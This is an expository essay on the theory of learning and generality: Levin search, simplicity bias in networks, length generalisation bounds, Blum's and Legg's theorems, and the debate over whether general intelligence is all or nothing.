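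The search works in phases. With a budget of 1,024 steps, it runs each 3-bit program for 128 steps and each 10-bit program for one step. It checks any output, and if nothing passes, it doubles the budget and starts again. A program of *l* bits that needs *T* steps will finish once the budget reaches 2^*l* × *T*. Including the earlier phases roughly doubles the total, which gives the bound of 2^(*l*+1) × *T* in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017).

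Theorists call 2^(*l*+1) a constant factor because it depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. It is the same for factoring a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one, so the search counts as optimal in the usual sense, which ignores constant factors. But finding a solution that needs a 40-bit program can take about 2^40, or roughly 10^12, times as long as running the program. If the program takes a thousandth of a second, the search can take 35 years, even without the doubling for earlier phases. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text. A million processors would reduce the 35 years to about 18 minutes, but finding a 60-bit program would take the same processors 36 years.

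The factor can make comparisons between methods misleading. Suppose an ordinary program solves a problem of size *n* in *n*² steps, and some undiscovered 40-bit program needs only *n*. Levin's search ranks as the faster of the two known methods because 2^40 × *n* is eventually smaller than *n*², but it is only faster once *n* exceeds about a trillion.

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Marcus Hutter removed most of the multiplicative slowdown. His algorithm searches through proofs as well as programs, so it can spend most of its time on one program that provably solves the problem quickly. According to *The program is still there* (2026), its running time is at most five times the proven time limit of any such program, plus a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the input. But according to the guide, this fixed amount is even larger than the factor it replaces.

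These figures are upper limits for a blind search through programs, so they don't prove that all learning needs that much computation. In ordinary training, the loss guides every adjustment, but training isn't guaranteed to find the short program if there is one. For restricted classes of tasks, learning can be guaranteed with far less computation.

Levin's search also needs a way to check whether a program is a solution. With training examples, the only available check is whether the program fits them, and in the oatmeal example both rules would pass. The search tends to return programs for which length plus the logarithm of running time is small. It therefore favours simple functions that a computer can apply in practice, but the search itself takes an impractical amount of computation.

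### Whether networks favour simple functions

If ordinary training had a similar preference and needed only manageable resources, that would partly explain why networks generalise at all. Their ability to represent any function can't explain it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even histograms can approximate arbitrary functions, and nobody expects much generality from them.

Some of the evidence comes from untrained networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studied networks that map seven bits to one. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of which have no short description. Networks with random weights computed simple functions much more often than would be expected if every function were equally likely. When the researchers drew the weights from a much wider range, the bias towards simple functions remained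 but was too weak for the networks to generalise well on the simpler tasks.

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the preference outside the tasks a network was built for. They rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays and advertisement clicks, into small images with one table entry per pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' design gave them no obvious advantage, but they still generalised. In another experiment, GPT-3 and language models with random weights both favoured number sequences with short descriptions.

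They linked simplicity to accuracy with a bound that uses Solomonoff's weights. If a program of *K* bits describes the trained network's function, then with probability 1 − δ over the choice of *n* training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function that can be compressed to 1,000 bits does at most about 8 percentage points worse on new cases than on the training data. For 10,000 bits, the limit is 24 points. The bound holds even if the network has many more weights than there are examples, because it depends on the compressed size rather than the number of weights. But the new cases must come from the training distribution, so if the network was trained on three-digit sums, the bound covers unused three-digit sums but not ten-digit ones.

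A theorem from 2026 connects program length to something that training already controls. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and networks trained this way tend to generalise better. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, analysed transformers that apply the same layer over and over, with a growing memory and weights stored at a fixed precision. For such a network, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function *f* is proportional to

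*K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*),

where *K*(*f*) is the function's program length. The ratio of the two sides approaches a constant as programs get longer. In the most economical networks, nearly all weights are zero, and the positions of the non-zero ones hold the program. Specifying a position in a large table takes about log₂ *K* bits, which is where the logarithm comes from. A program of a million bits would need some 50,000 non-zero weights.

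So a network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights is close to the shortest program that fits them. Musat notes that this applies only to the best possible setting of the weights, and that the proof does not show that training reaches it. Because short programs are hard to find, there is good reason to doubt that it does in general. Musat also looked at very wide networks of this type with independently drawn random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights stayed finite, almost all of the networks never produced any output, and if it didn't, almost none had small weights. These random networks therefore match Solomonoff's prior poorly, though Musat leaves open whether networks with large random weights favour short programs for some other reason.

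### Simple in which language?

The deepest criticism of all this work is philosophical. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that it confuses two kinds of simplicity. According to theorems in classical learning theory, if a learner chooses from a small enough class of functions, its performance on the training data is a good guide to its performance on new cases. The same guarantee holds for a small class of bizarre functions, because the simplicity of the individual functions makes no difference.

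Training selects from a large class of functions. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. The same networks generalised well when the labels were correct. In response, researchers looked for simplicity in the individual function that training produces. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good predictions without a further assumption about the data. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used is valid, but it is useful only if a function with a short description in the chosen language happens to fit the data.

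Even in the oatmeal example, which rule is shorter depends on the language. With gates that compute AND or OR of two bits, the last-two-bits rule takes one gate and the majority rule takes four. In a language whose basic operation is to count the 1s in the input, the majority rule is shorter, because the last-two-bits rule first has to discard a bit.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the claim that the world is simple too sweeping to explain much. They take more seriously the idea that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar complaint about Goldblum's argument, asking "low complexity relative to what, and why". The success of networks so far is a reason drawn from experience, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning from experience too.

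Their own answer is to measure the length of a program given everything the learner can already look up, such as software libraries or the web. They prove that, by this measure, a rival method can beat Solomonoff's prediction only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary. But it gives less support to the hope of generality from narrow data, because a learner that can consult the web, or weights trained on it, already has broad data.

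Even with an agreed language, a learner trained on narrow data can choose the wrong rule. If simplicity is measured in AND and OR gates, a learner that favours simple functions will choose the last-two-bits rule after seeing the five labels above. If the majority rule is the true one, it will be wrong about 101 and 110, and a stronger preference for simplicity would only make that mistake more certain. The learner would need both missing labels to correct itself, and narrow training data may include neither. If it saw only that 101 has the label 1, it could switch to a two-gate rule that answers 1 when the last bit and at least one of the others are 1, and it would still be wrong about 110.

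## What it costs to be general over a limited class of tasks

Levin's search takes a lot of computation because it has to allow for every possible program, but few people need a system that can learn everything computable. A network that saw only short examples of a few thousand tasks and could then do those tasks at any length would be remarkable. It would have partial generality, meaning competence that extends beyond the training data but not to every task. Theorists study partial generality by fixing a class of functions and asking how much training data a learner needs, and how long the programs must be, to get every function in the class exactly right.

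### Gold's learner

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied how a learner could work out an unknown language from examples. A language here is any set of strings. In one version, a source that Gold called an informant supplies strings one at a time, each labeled 1 if it belongs to the language and 0 if it doesn't. Every string eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses a rule. It identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on one rule that is correct for all strings.

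Gold's solution is to list the rules of the class and always guess the first one that fits every label so far. Suppose the true rule is the 500th. Any earlier rule that describes a different language is wrong about at least one string, and the informant will eventually supply that string. At most 499 such strings are needed to eliminate the wrong rules ahead of the true one. This works for any class whose rules a computer can list, provided every rule gives an answer for every string. It doesn't work for the class of all computable languages, because no computer can list exactly those programs that always give an answer.

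The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. The string that eliminates the 312th rule might have a million symbols, and the learner never gets confirmation that its current guess is final.

Learning is much harder without labelled examples of strings outside the language. By Gold's negative theorem, which appears in *Inductive Inference and Language Learning*, no learner can identify a class of languages from members alone if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of all strings of 1s. An opponent shows the learner the string 1 repeatedly until it guesses the language that contains only 1, then adds 11 until it guesses the language that contains only 1 and 11, and so on. If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, it fails on that stage's finite language; otherwise it changes its guess forever and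 fails on the infinite one.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to language models trained on next-token prediction, although their text also comes without labelled errors. It allows strings to come in any order, including one designed to mislead, whereas a training distribution has fixed probabilities. If a string that we would expect to be common never appears, its absence is evidence that it isn't part of the language.

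### How many strings determine a finite automaton

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked how long the training strings must be for a learner to find a rule that is correct at every length. Correctness at every length is a strict form of length generalisation, which means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Their learner receives every string of 0s and 1s up to some length, with labels. It tries rules from the simplest to the most complex and returns the first one that fits.

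The researchers' clearest result is about finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. An automaton reads a string once from left to right, and the state it ends in determines the string's label. If the smallest automaton for the true rule has *c* states, the labels of all strings up to length 2*c* − 2 are enough to identify it.

For two states, that means strings of up to two symbols. Suppose the empty string and 0 have the label 0, and 1 has the label 1. Four rules with at most two states fit these labels, and they disagree about 10 and 11:

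| Rule: the label is 1 if the string ... | Label of 10 | Label of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| has an odd number of 1s | 1 | 0 |
| ends in 1 | 0 | 1 |
| contains at least one 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ends in an odd-length run of 1s | 0 | 0 |

Two more labels therefore determine the rule for strings of every length.

In general, the learner has to find out where each state leads. Some string of at most *c* − 1 symbols reaches any given state, and one more symbol leads to the next. The learner identifies that next state by comparing what happens after various continuations. In the smallest automaton, some continuation of at most *c* − 2 symbols distinguishes any two states. The longest string the learner needs therefore has *c* + (*c* − 2) symbols.

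An automaton with ten states requires strings up to length 18, of which there are 524,287. Each additional state roughly quadruples the number, so 20 states require about 550 billion. If the learner knew that ten states were enough, fewer than 200 well-chosen strings would identify any given ten-state automaton, but choosing them requires knowledge of the automaton.

The result applies to addition. A machine that checks sums column by column from the right needs only three states, for no carry, a carry and an error. Chen and colleagues' argument works for any finite set of symbols. In binary, each column contains one bit from each number and one from the proposed answer, so it can take eight forms. The 4,681 strings of up to four columns would determine the correct check for numbers of any length. But this depends on the class containing only automata and on someone having already lined up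 the digits in columns.

The learner also can't determine from the data alone whether it has seen enough. The rules "exactly one 1" and "an odd number of 1s" give the same labels on all seven strings of up to two symbols, and first disagree on 111. The first rule needs three states and the second needs two, so a learner that prefers the simplest automaton would choose the second, and nothing in those seven strings would count against it. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee its answer is correct if it is given a limit on the rule's complexity in advance and can compute how much data that limit requires. Without such a limit, no learner can guarantee this even for the class of all finite languages.

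### Why no such formula exists for grammars

Context-free grammars describe nested structures, such as matching brackets. A grammar of this kind consists of rules for replacing a symbol with a string, which may itself contain replaceable symbols. One grammar has the two rules

*S* → 0*S*1 and *S* → nothing,

and it produces the empty string, 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of 0s.

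Gold's learner identifies context-free grammars in the limit. For grammars up to any given size *c*, some length of training string is enough, because there are only finitely many such grammars. But Chen and colleagues prove that no computer program can calculate that length, or even an upper limit on it, for every *c*.

If such a program existed, you could test whether two grammars produce the same language by taking the size of the larger one, calculating the sufficient length, and comparing the grammars on every string up to that length. A computer can do each comparison, because it can check whether a grammar produces a given string. Any disagreement would show that the languages differ. If there were none, the languages would have to be the same, because otherwise the strings up to that length would not have been enough for a learner to tell which grammar was the true one. This procedure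 would decide whether any two grammars are equivalent, but that problem is undecidable, meaning that no program solves it in every case. It is undecidable even for linear grammars, in which each rule has at most one replaceable symbol on the right, as in the example.

The converse also holds. If a program can decide whether two rules in a class are equivalent, it can go through all pairs of rules up to complexity *c*, skip the equivalent ones, and find the shortest string on which the two rules in each remaining pair disagree. The required length is that of the longest such string.

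This result covers the worst case. A learner that tries the simplest grammars first may well find the grammar for 0011 and 000111 from a few short strings. The theorem also concerns rules that are correct at every length, which is more than most users need. A network that learned from strings of 20 symbols and was reliable up to 1,000 would be very useful, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define this weaker kind of success.

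### Rules that transformers can compute

To get closer to neural networks, Chen and colleagues turned to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often something has occurred up to each position, then add, subtract and compare the counts. C-RASP can express everything that transformers with finite-precision numbers can compute, and possibly more. The researchers proved bounds for two simple kinds of C-RASP program.

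A one-layer program of this kind gives the label 1 if

*a* · *s* − *b* · *n* − *d* > 0,

where *s* is the number of 1s in the string and *n* is its length. The parameters *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers no larger in size than some limit *T*, and *a* is positive. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0, the program tests whether more than half the symbols are 1s. Training strings up to a length proportional to *T*² are enough to identify the true program.

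The reason is roughly geometric. On a graph of *s* against *n*, each program corresponds to a straight line and gives the label 1 to strings above it. Two lines with different slopes cross at a length of at most 2*T*². Because the parameters are whole numbers, the slopes differ by at least 1/*T*², so after another *T*² symbols the lines are at least one unit apart. For slopes between 0 and 1, some string then falls between the lines, and the two programs label it differently.

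Besides needing long strings, the learner is supposed to be trained on every string, and there are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 symbols. A learner designed around the fact that only *s* and *n* matter could manage with one string for each combination, or 5,151 in total. Much of the advantage of a restricted class therefore depends on whether the learner can use the restriction.

In the two-layer programs, each of *K* units, called heads, tests at every position whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a threshold. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the number of times each test succeeded and compares it with a multiple of the string's length. The sufficient length is now a power of *T* whose exponent may grow in proportion to *K*. Chen and colleagues have not proved that such long strings are necessary, but their best guess is that a length of around *T*^*K* is needed when *K*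 is at most about log *T*. For *T* = 1,000 and *K* = 3, that would be a billion symbols. They have no bound for three-layer programs, and commercial language models have dozens of layers.

Their learner also differs a great deal from a network trained in the ordinary way, because it has unlimited computing power and always finds the simplest rule that fits. Even for automata, finding the smallest one that fits an arbitrary set of examples is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, uses only a sample of the strings and may find a complicated rule that happens to fit them.

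The positive results for the ideal learner therefore don't carry over to trained networks, but the negative ones do, because no method can tell which of two rules is true from training strings on which they agree. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no learner can succeed with shorter strings than their learner needs. So when a transformer fails on longer inputs, the failure alone doesn't show whether training missed a simple rule that the data would have identified or the strings were too short for any learner.

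### Blum's size theorem

Gold's method requires rules that always give an answer. One can guarantee this by writing the rules in a programming language in which every program halts, such as one that allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. But programs in such a language can be much longer than equivalent programs in an unrestricted language.

Manuel Blum proved in "On the Size of Machines" (1967) that a language in which every program halts needs far longer programs than a universal language for some functions that both can express. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post about programming languages, explains the theorem in modern terms. For any such language *L* for functions on the natural numbers, and any computable margin *g*, such as *g*(*n*) = 2^*n* or something that grows far faster, *L* can express a function whose shortest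 program in *L* is longer than *g*(*n*), where *n* is the length of the function's shortest program in a universal language.

A version of the proof, for languages that can express any finite table, goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number *m* and number all the *L*-programs of at most *m* bits, starting from 0.
2. Define a function *f* by running program *k* on the input *k* and adding 1 to its output. For inputs beyond the last program, let *f* be 0.
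3. Each program on the list disagrees with *f* on at least one input, so no *L*-program of at most *m* bits computes *f*. But a longer one does, because *f* is just a finite table followed by zeros.
4. A universal language can compute *f* with an interpreter for *L*, which has a fixed length, and a description of *m*.

The description of *m* can be very short even if *m* is enormous. Let *g*(*n*) = 2^*n* and *m* = 2^1,000,000. If the interpreter and the rest of the code fit into a million bits, *f* has a universal program of at most a million bits, but every *L*-program for it has more than 2^1,000,000 bits. The proof requires every *L*-program to halt, because otherwise the interpreter could run forever on one of them and *f* would have no value there.

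*L* can't contain such an interpreter, because it could then express a function that differs from all of its own programs. According to the blog post, programs in *L* are longer because their code has to include, in effect, the proof that they will halt, which a programmer can leave out of the code in a universal language.

Blum's theorem also applies to transformers that answer in a single pass, if we treat the weights as the program. A single pass always ends, and a large enough transformer can store any finite table. Some functions therefore require an enormous number of weights in a single-pass transformer, even though a universal machine could compute them with a short program.

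Those functions may not be ones that anyone would want, however. The proof constructs its function only to differ from what other programs compute, and the function's short program is too slow to be practical because it has to run every *L*-program of up to *m* bits. Suppose *L* allows any program with a timer that stops it after *n*² steps on an input of length *n*. Any universal program that always finishes within that time then has a version in *L* that is only slightly longer. The huge increase in length is possible only for functions whose short programs are slower than this.

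### Predictors that can learn more must be longer

A similar requirement applies to learners. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* studies programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor must always halt, but there is no limit on how much time or data it can use. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

The argument starts from Putnam's trick of building a sequence that contradicts a given predictor at every step. Legg then counted the length of the program that produces this sequence, which is the predictor's length plus a fixed amount for the extra code. A predictor of 10,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence whose program is not much longer than 10,000 bits. So any predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least about *n* bits long.

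This is close to the true minimum, because *n* bits plus about 2 log₂ *n* more and a fixed amount of code are enough. Besides the fixed code, the predictor needs only the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, ignores the others, and uses the first one that fits the sequence so far. Without that number, it might wait forever for a program that will never produce another bit.

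A complex sequence doesn't always need a complex predictor. A program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a million random bits come first. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program writes the *n*th bit within 2^*n* steps, for all sufficiently large *n*. So the sequences that need long predictors are extremely slow to compute, and this holds even if 2^*n* is replaced with a much faster-growing limit.

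It is also hard to prove that a predictor is general. For any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, there is a value of *n* above which no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits, even if it does. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. This program would need only enough bits to specify *n* and the axioms, which is too few because describing such a predictor takes about *n* bits. Legg puts the limit at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and universal machine. Above that, developers would have to rely on experiments.

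Zhang and colleagues trained each of their networks on a single automaton rule. A complete description of such a network needs only the training code, the eight bits of the rule, and the seed for the random number generator. If these fit into a megabyte, so does the description, even if the network has billions of weights. By Legg's theorem, the network then fails on some sequence whose program is little longer than a megabyte. Training it for longer on the same rule barely changes that limit. Web text can add far more information, because no short program is known to generate it.

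But Legg's short predictor shows that a system with a short description can still learn anything people could realistically compute. The predictor is very slow, though. After *n* bits of input, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, or about 4 trillion steps in total after 20 bits and 5 × 10^30 after 50.

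## Whether generality is all or nothing

Legg's short predictor could learn any sequence that people could realistically compute, but only after an impractically large number of steps. Whether it counts as general depends on whether generality means what a system could learn eventually or what it learns in a reasonable time. People who think generality is all or nothing usually have the first meaning in mind. If they are right, narrow data either gives a network the general ability or doesn't, and partial generality may not mean the network is getting closer to it.

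### Deutsch's jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes several inventions that improved gradually and then suddenly covered everything in some domain, which he calls a jump to universality. Writing ever larger numbers in Roman numerals requires new symbols or long rows of the largest one. In the Indian system that replaced them, a digit's value depends on its position, so ten digits are enough for every whole number. A script with a sign for each word needs another sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell new words with its existing letters. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could tabulate only certain functions, while his unfinished Analytical Engine would have been a universal computer.

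Each of these systems is universal in only one domain. An alphabet, for example, doesn't help with long division. A network can also jump to universality within one domain. If it replaces a table of three-digit sums with the schoolbook method of addition, it can do every sum instead of only 810,000, but it still can't multiply.

Deutsch makes the much larger claim that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He argues that if an alien mind could grasp a theory that people couldn't, its advantage could only be speed or memory, both of which computers can give people. He expects artificial intelligence to arrive by a jump of the same kind, and he doesn't count better imitation of human conversation as progress towards it.

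The weak step in this argument is from computing to understanding. With enough paper and time, a person could work through any program by hand, including one that plays perfect chess. That wouldn't tell them how to find such a program, and finding it is most of what we would call intelligence. Deutsch thinks people find things out by guessing explanations and criticising them, and that this ability is also universal. But its universality needs a separate argument, because a universal computer doesn't have this ability until someone programs it.

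### Ruthenis's case for a threshold

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He concludes that safety methods developed on systems without general intelligence will fail on systems that have it.

He starts with two precedents. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness can't do everything a Turing-complete system can, so an important ability can be all or nothing. A few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty lead to the laws of probability and no others, so there may be only one correct way to do some things. Neither precedent proves anything about intelligence, and he offers them mainly to make the idea seem less strange.

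Ruthenis's first premise about intelligence is that people can model any mathematical object. They do this partly by grouping things, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. The groups follow different rules from their parts, but people learn those rules too. Some systems are too complicated to hold in the mind, but pen and paper help, so Ruthenis treats this as a limit on how much people can hold in mind rather than on what kinds of things they can understand. As evidence, he points out that people have yet to find anything they can't model. If some kinds of things were beyond human understanding, he would expect some animals to succeed by methods that no person could work out.

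The other premise is that any capable agent needs this ability. The argument is that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to use simplified models. It can't know what form the next useful model will take, since biology, particle physics and geopolitics have little in common, so it must be able to handle any of them. This argument seems too broad, because it also applies to crows. A crow is smaller than its world and has to simplify it, but it doesn't need to model particle physics. An agent needs models of the situations it meets, which may be a much smaller set.

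Ruthenis adds the caveat that a system may have to grow into its generality. The general component might have little computing power at first, the system might seldom use it, or instincts might override it. He notes that humans lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. A "weak" general system would behave almost exactly like one with no generality, and he doubts that anyone could tell them apart from the outside.

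Ruthenis uses the language models of 2023 as an example. If you give one *vulpnftj* = −1 and ask for 3 + *vulpnftj*, it outputs 2, although that name almost certainly never appeared in its training data. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made slot for variable names. Above that would be a module for solving equations, and then one for mathematical reasoning, each with slots that the prompt fills. Such a model can adapt only in ways that training has prepared it for, and it can't build a new module. He put the chance that GPT-4 was already a weak general system at under 2%.

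He also concedes that a model that has mastered a hundred board games may be able to play a new one. With enough modules, he grants, this could lead to full generality, though he suspects it would be extremely inefficient. If so, generality can be reached gradually, and the threshold only separates efficient from inefficient ways of being general.

The caveat also makes the theory hard to test. A sudden rise in ability would support it, but a slow rise wouldn't count against it, because a general system that was still developing its abilities would also improve slowly.

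### A threshold that machines passed long ago

cfoster0, the most persistent critic in the comments on Ruthenis's essay, accepts that computation has a threshold but points out that it is so low that Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, is past it. If thinking has a similar threshold, the recurrent networks of 1995 may have crossed it too. Someone or something still has to find useful programs for the machine to run, and crossing the threshold doesn't make that easy.

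cfoster0 also asks where in a mind the sudden change is supposed to happen. It could be in the architecture, but a memory and a finite set of states are enough for a universal one. It could be in the learning algorithm, and fully general algorithms do exist on paper. One is Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings, weighted as in Solomonoff's method. But cfoster0 knows of no case in which approximations to it improved results as much as more modest changes did.

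The remaining factor is content, the concepts, facts and methods that a mind has accumulated. Language and culture let each human generation build on what earlier ones worked out, which might explain the gap between people and other animals even if people have no extra general ability. On this account, the gap grew gradually rather than in a jump, because content accumulates by degrees.

Ruthenis replied that if a general algorithm were simple and useful even in small machines, programmers would have discovered it last century and would now use it for everything. But an algorithm can be simple and general yet very slow. Levin's search, for example, is too slow for ordinary tasks such as sorting a list.

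His other reply is that language and culture are impossible without general intelligence, so an explanation that mentions only culture already includes the all-or-nothing ability. cfoster0 thinks animals' existing powers of abstraction and planning could have been enough for language to develop, and regards this as an empirical question, which facts about Turing machines can't settle.

### Planning with any model

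When pressed on this, Ruthenis said he meant both Turing completeness, which lets a system build a model of any environment, and a planning algorithm that can use whatever model the system has built, without first practising in that environment.

Suppose you have forgotten everything about noughts and crosses. Someone explains the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. They expect you to win comfortably, because you can work out from the rules that the centre is a good square. An animal, by contrast, has to taste a new fruit to learn whether it is good.

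A very simple program can pass the test of accepting a new model and planning with it without practice. Given the rules of tic-tac-toe, it can follow all 255,168 possible games to the end and choose moves that never lose. The same program works for any finite two-player game without chance or hidden information. Few people would call it intelligent. To play chess this way, it would have to follow more games than there are atoms in the observable universe.

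A person chooses a move in tic-tac-toe by noticing that the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two, not by going through all the games. But they probably know to count lines because of experience with other games and puzzles. The thought experiment removes only their memory of tic-tac-toe, not this other experience, so it can't separate a general planning ability from a large stock of useful content.

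If the planner can take unlimited time, programmers have had one for decades, and it achieves little. If it has to be quick, Turing completeness can't make it all or nothing, because speed comes in degrees. Ruthenis seems to want a quick one, since he also describes general intelligence as finding good guidelines for a new environment without much trial and error. But no planner can be quick in every environment. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 40 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^40 − 1 moves, or about 35,000 years at one move per second.

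Ruthenis proposed a better test for language models. Researchers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics, train a model only on what was known by a certain date, and guide it through the later discoveries. Each discovery should be a small step from the one before, but together they should be too far to reach in one step, so the model would have to build on its own new ideas. This would test whether a network can go beyond restricted data, but the result would probably be a matter of degree, since some models would get further than others.

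### Limited memory and steep returns

Another commenter could see a sharp line between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only by assuming the unlimited memory of a true Turing machine. Real minds differ in resources, which vary smoothly, and in knowledge, which varies less smoothly but is still not binary. When this commenter tried to treat general intelligence as all or nothing, they alternated between "doubting that humans have it" and believing that most animals and language models do.

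A third commenter suggested that ability might behave like the sum of a geometric series, and compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. For example, suppose that every new idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. A single idea then produces

1 + *r* + *r*² + ... = 1 / (1 − *r*)

ideas in total, as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. This does look like a threshold, but any real mind runs out of time. If the chain stops after 100 terms, the total rises steeply and passes *r* = 1 without a jump:

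| *r* | Total with no time limit | Total of the first 100 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63 |
| 1 | unlimited | 100 |
| 1.01 | unlimited | 170 |

Someone who saw the total rise from 10 to 100 might well conclude that an all-or-nothing property had appeared, although *r* had only increased from 0.9 to 1. Steep progress is therefore weak evidence for such a property.

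### LeCun and Hassabis

A similar public dispute began in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people's generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play at once.

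LeCun had held this view for some time. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is quite specialised. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he also said at Columbia University that the problems people can imagine are simply the ones they can imagine. If he is right, people might not recognise a problem they couldn't model, so Ruthenis's claim that they have never met one proves little. But people can learn about some of their limits indirectly. For example, biologists know that bats hunt moths by echo, though people can't.

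Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. But he wrote that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He thought people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, was more remarkable than their imperfect play.

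LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is extremely inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

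After that concession, the two men disagree about little except which fact the word "general" should describe. But Hassabis overstated what a single system can learn. By Putnam's argument, no single predictor that a computer can run learns every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people have either universal intelligence, which they take to mean acting well in every computable environment, or general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, which they take to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They argue that evolution made people good at adapting to a limited range of tasks that mattered for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history,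 is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play much better are no longer hard to write.

They propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but they won't call it general and don't want human performance as the benchmark. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

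The definition is all or nothing. A system that could learn to beat people at every task but one wouldn't meet it, even though the proposed measure, learning speed, comes in degrees.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add that a finite amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. But the theorem averages over all possible tasks equally, and the point about energy assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they compete for the network's capacity. Which effect is stronger depends on the tasks and has to be measured. Their point about planning is more convincing. Even standard planning problems become intractable in the worst case, so an agent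 that limits the environments it has to deal with can avoid computation that a fully general agent can't.

### Counting the functions

LeCun's claim about the fraction of functions can be made exact. A yes-or-no function of *n* bits assigns an answer to each of the 2^*n* possible inputs. Each answer can be chosen independently, so there are 2^(2^*n*) such functions. For three bits, that is 256, one for each elementary cellular automaton. There are 65,536 functions of four bits and about 4.3 billion of five.

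A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 16 trillion bits. Its weights therefore have 2^(16 trillion) possible settings, and each setting computes at most one function. A function of 43-bit inputs has about 8.8 trillion answers, so this count doesn't rule out any of those functions. With 44-bit inputs, which are shorter than six characters of ordinary text, a function has about 17.6 trillion answers. That is more than the weights can hold, so the network can represent at most one in 2^(1.6 trillion) of these functions.

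Doubling the number of weights raises the limit by only one bit, so a larger network hardly helps. The same calculation applies to brains. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, which is probably generous, it can't represent most functions of 52 bits. A brain's input is far larger than that, since the optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres.

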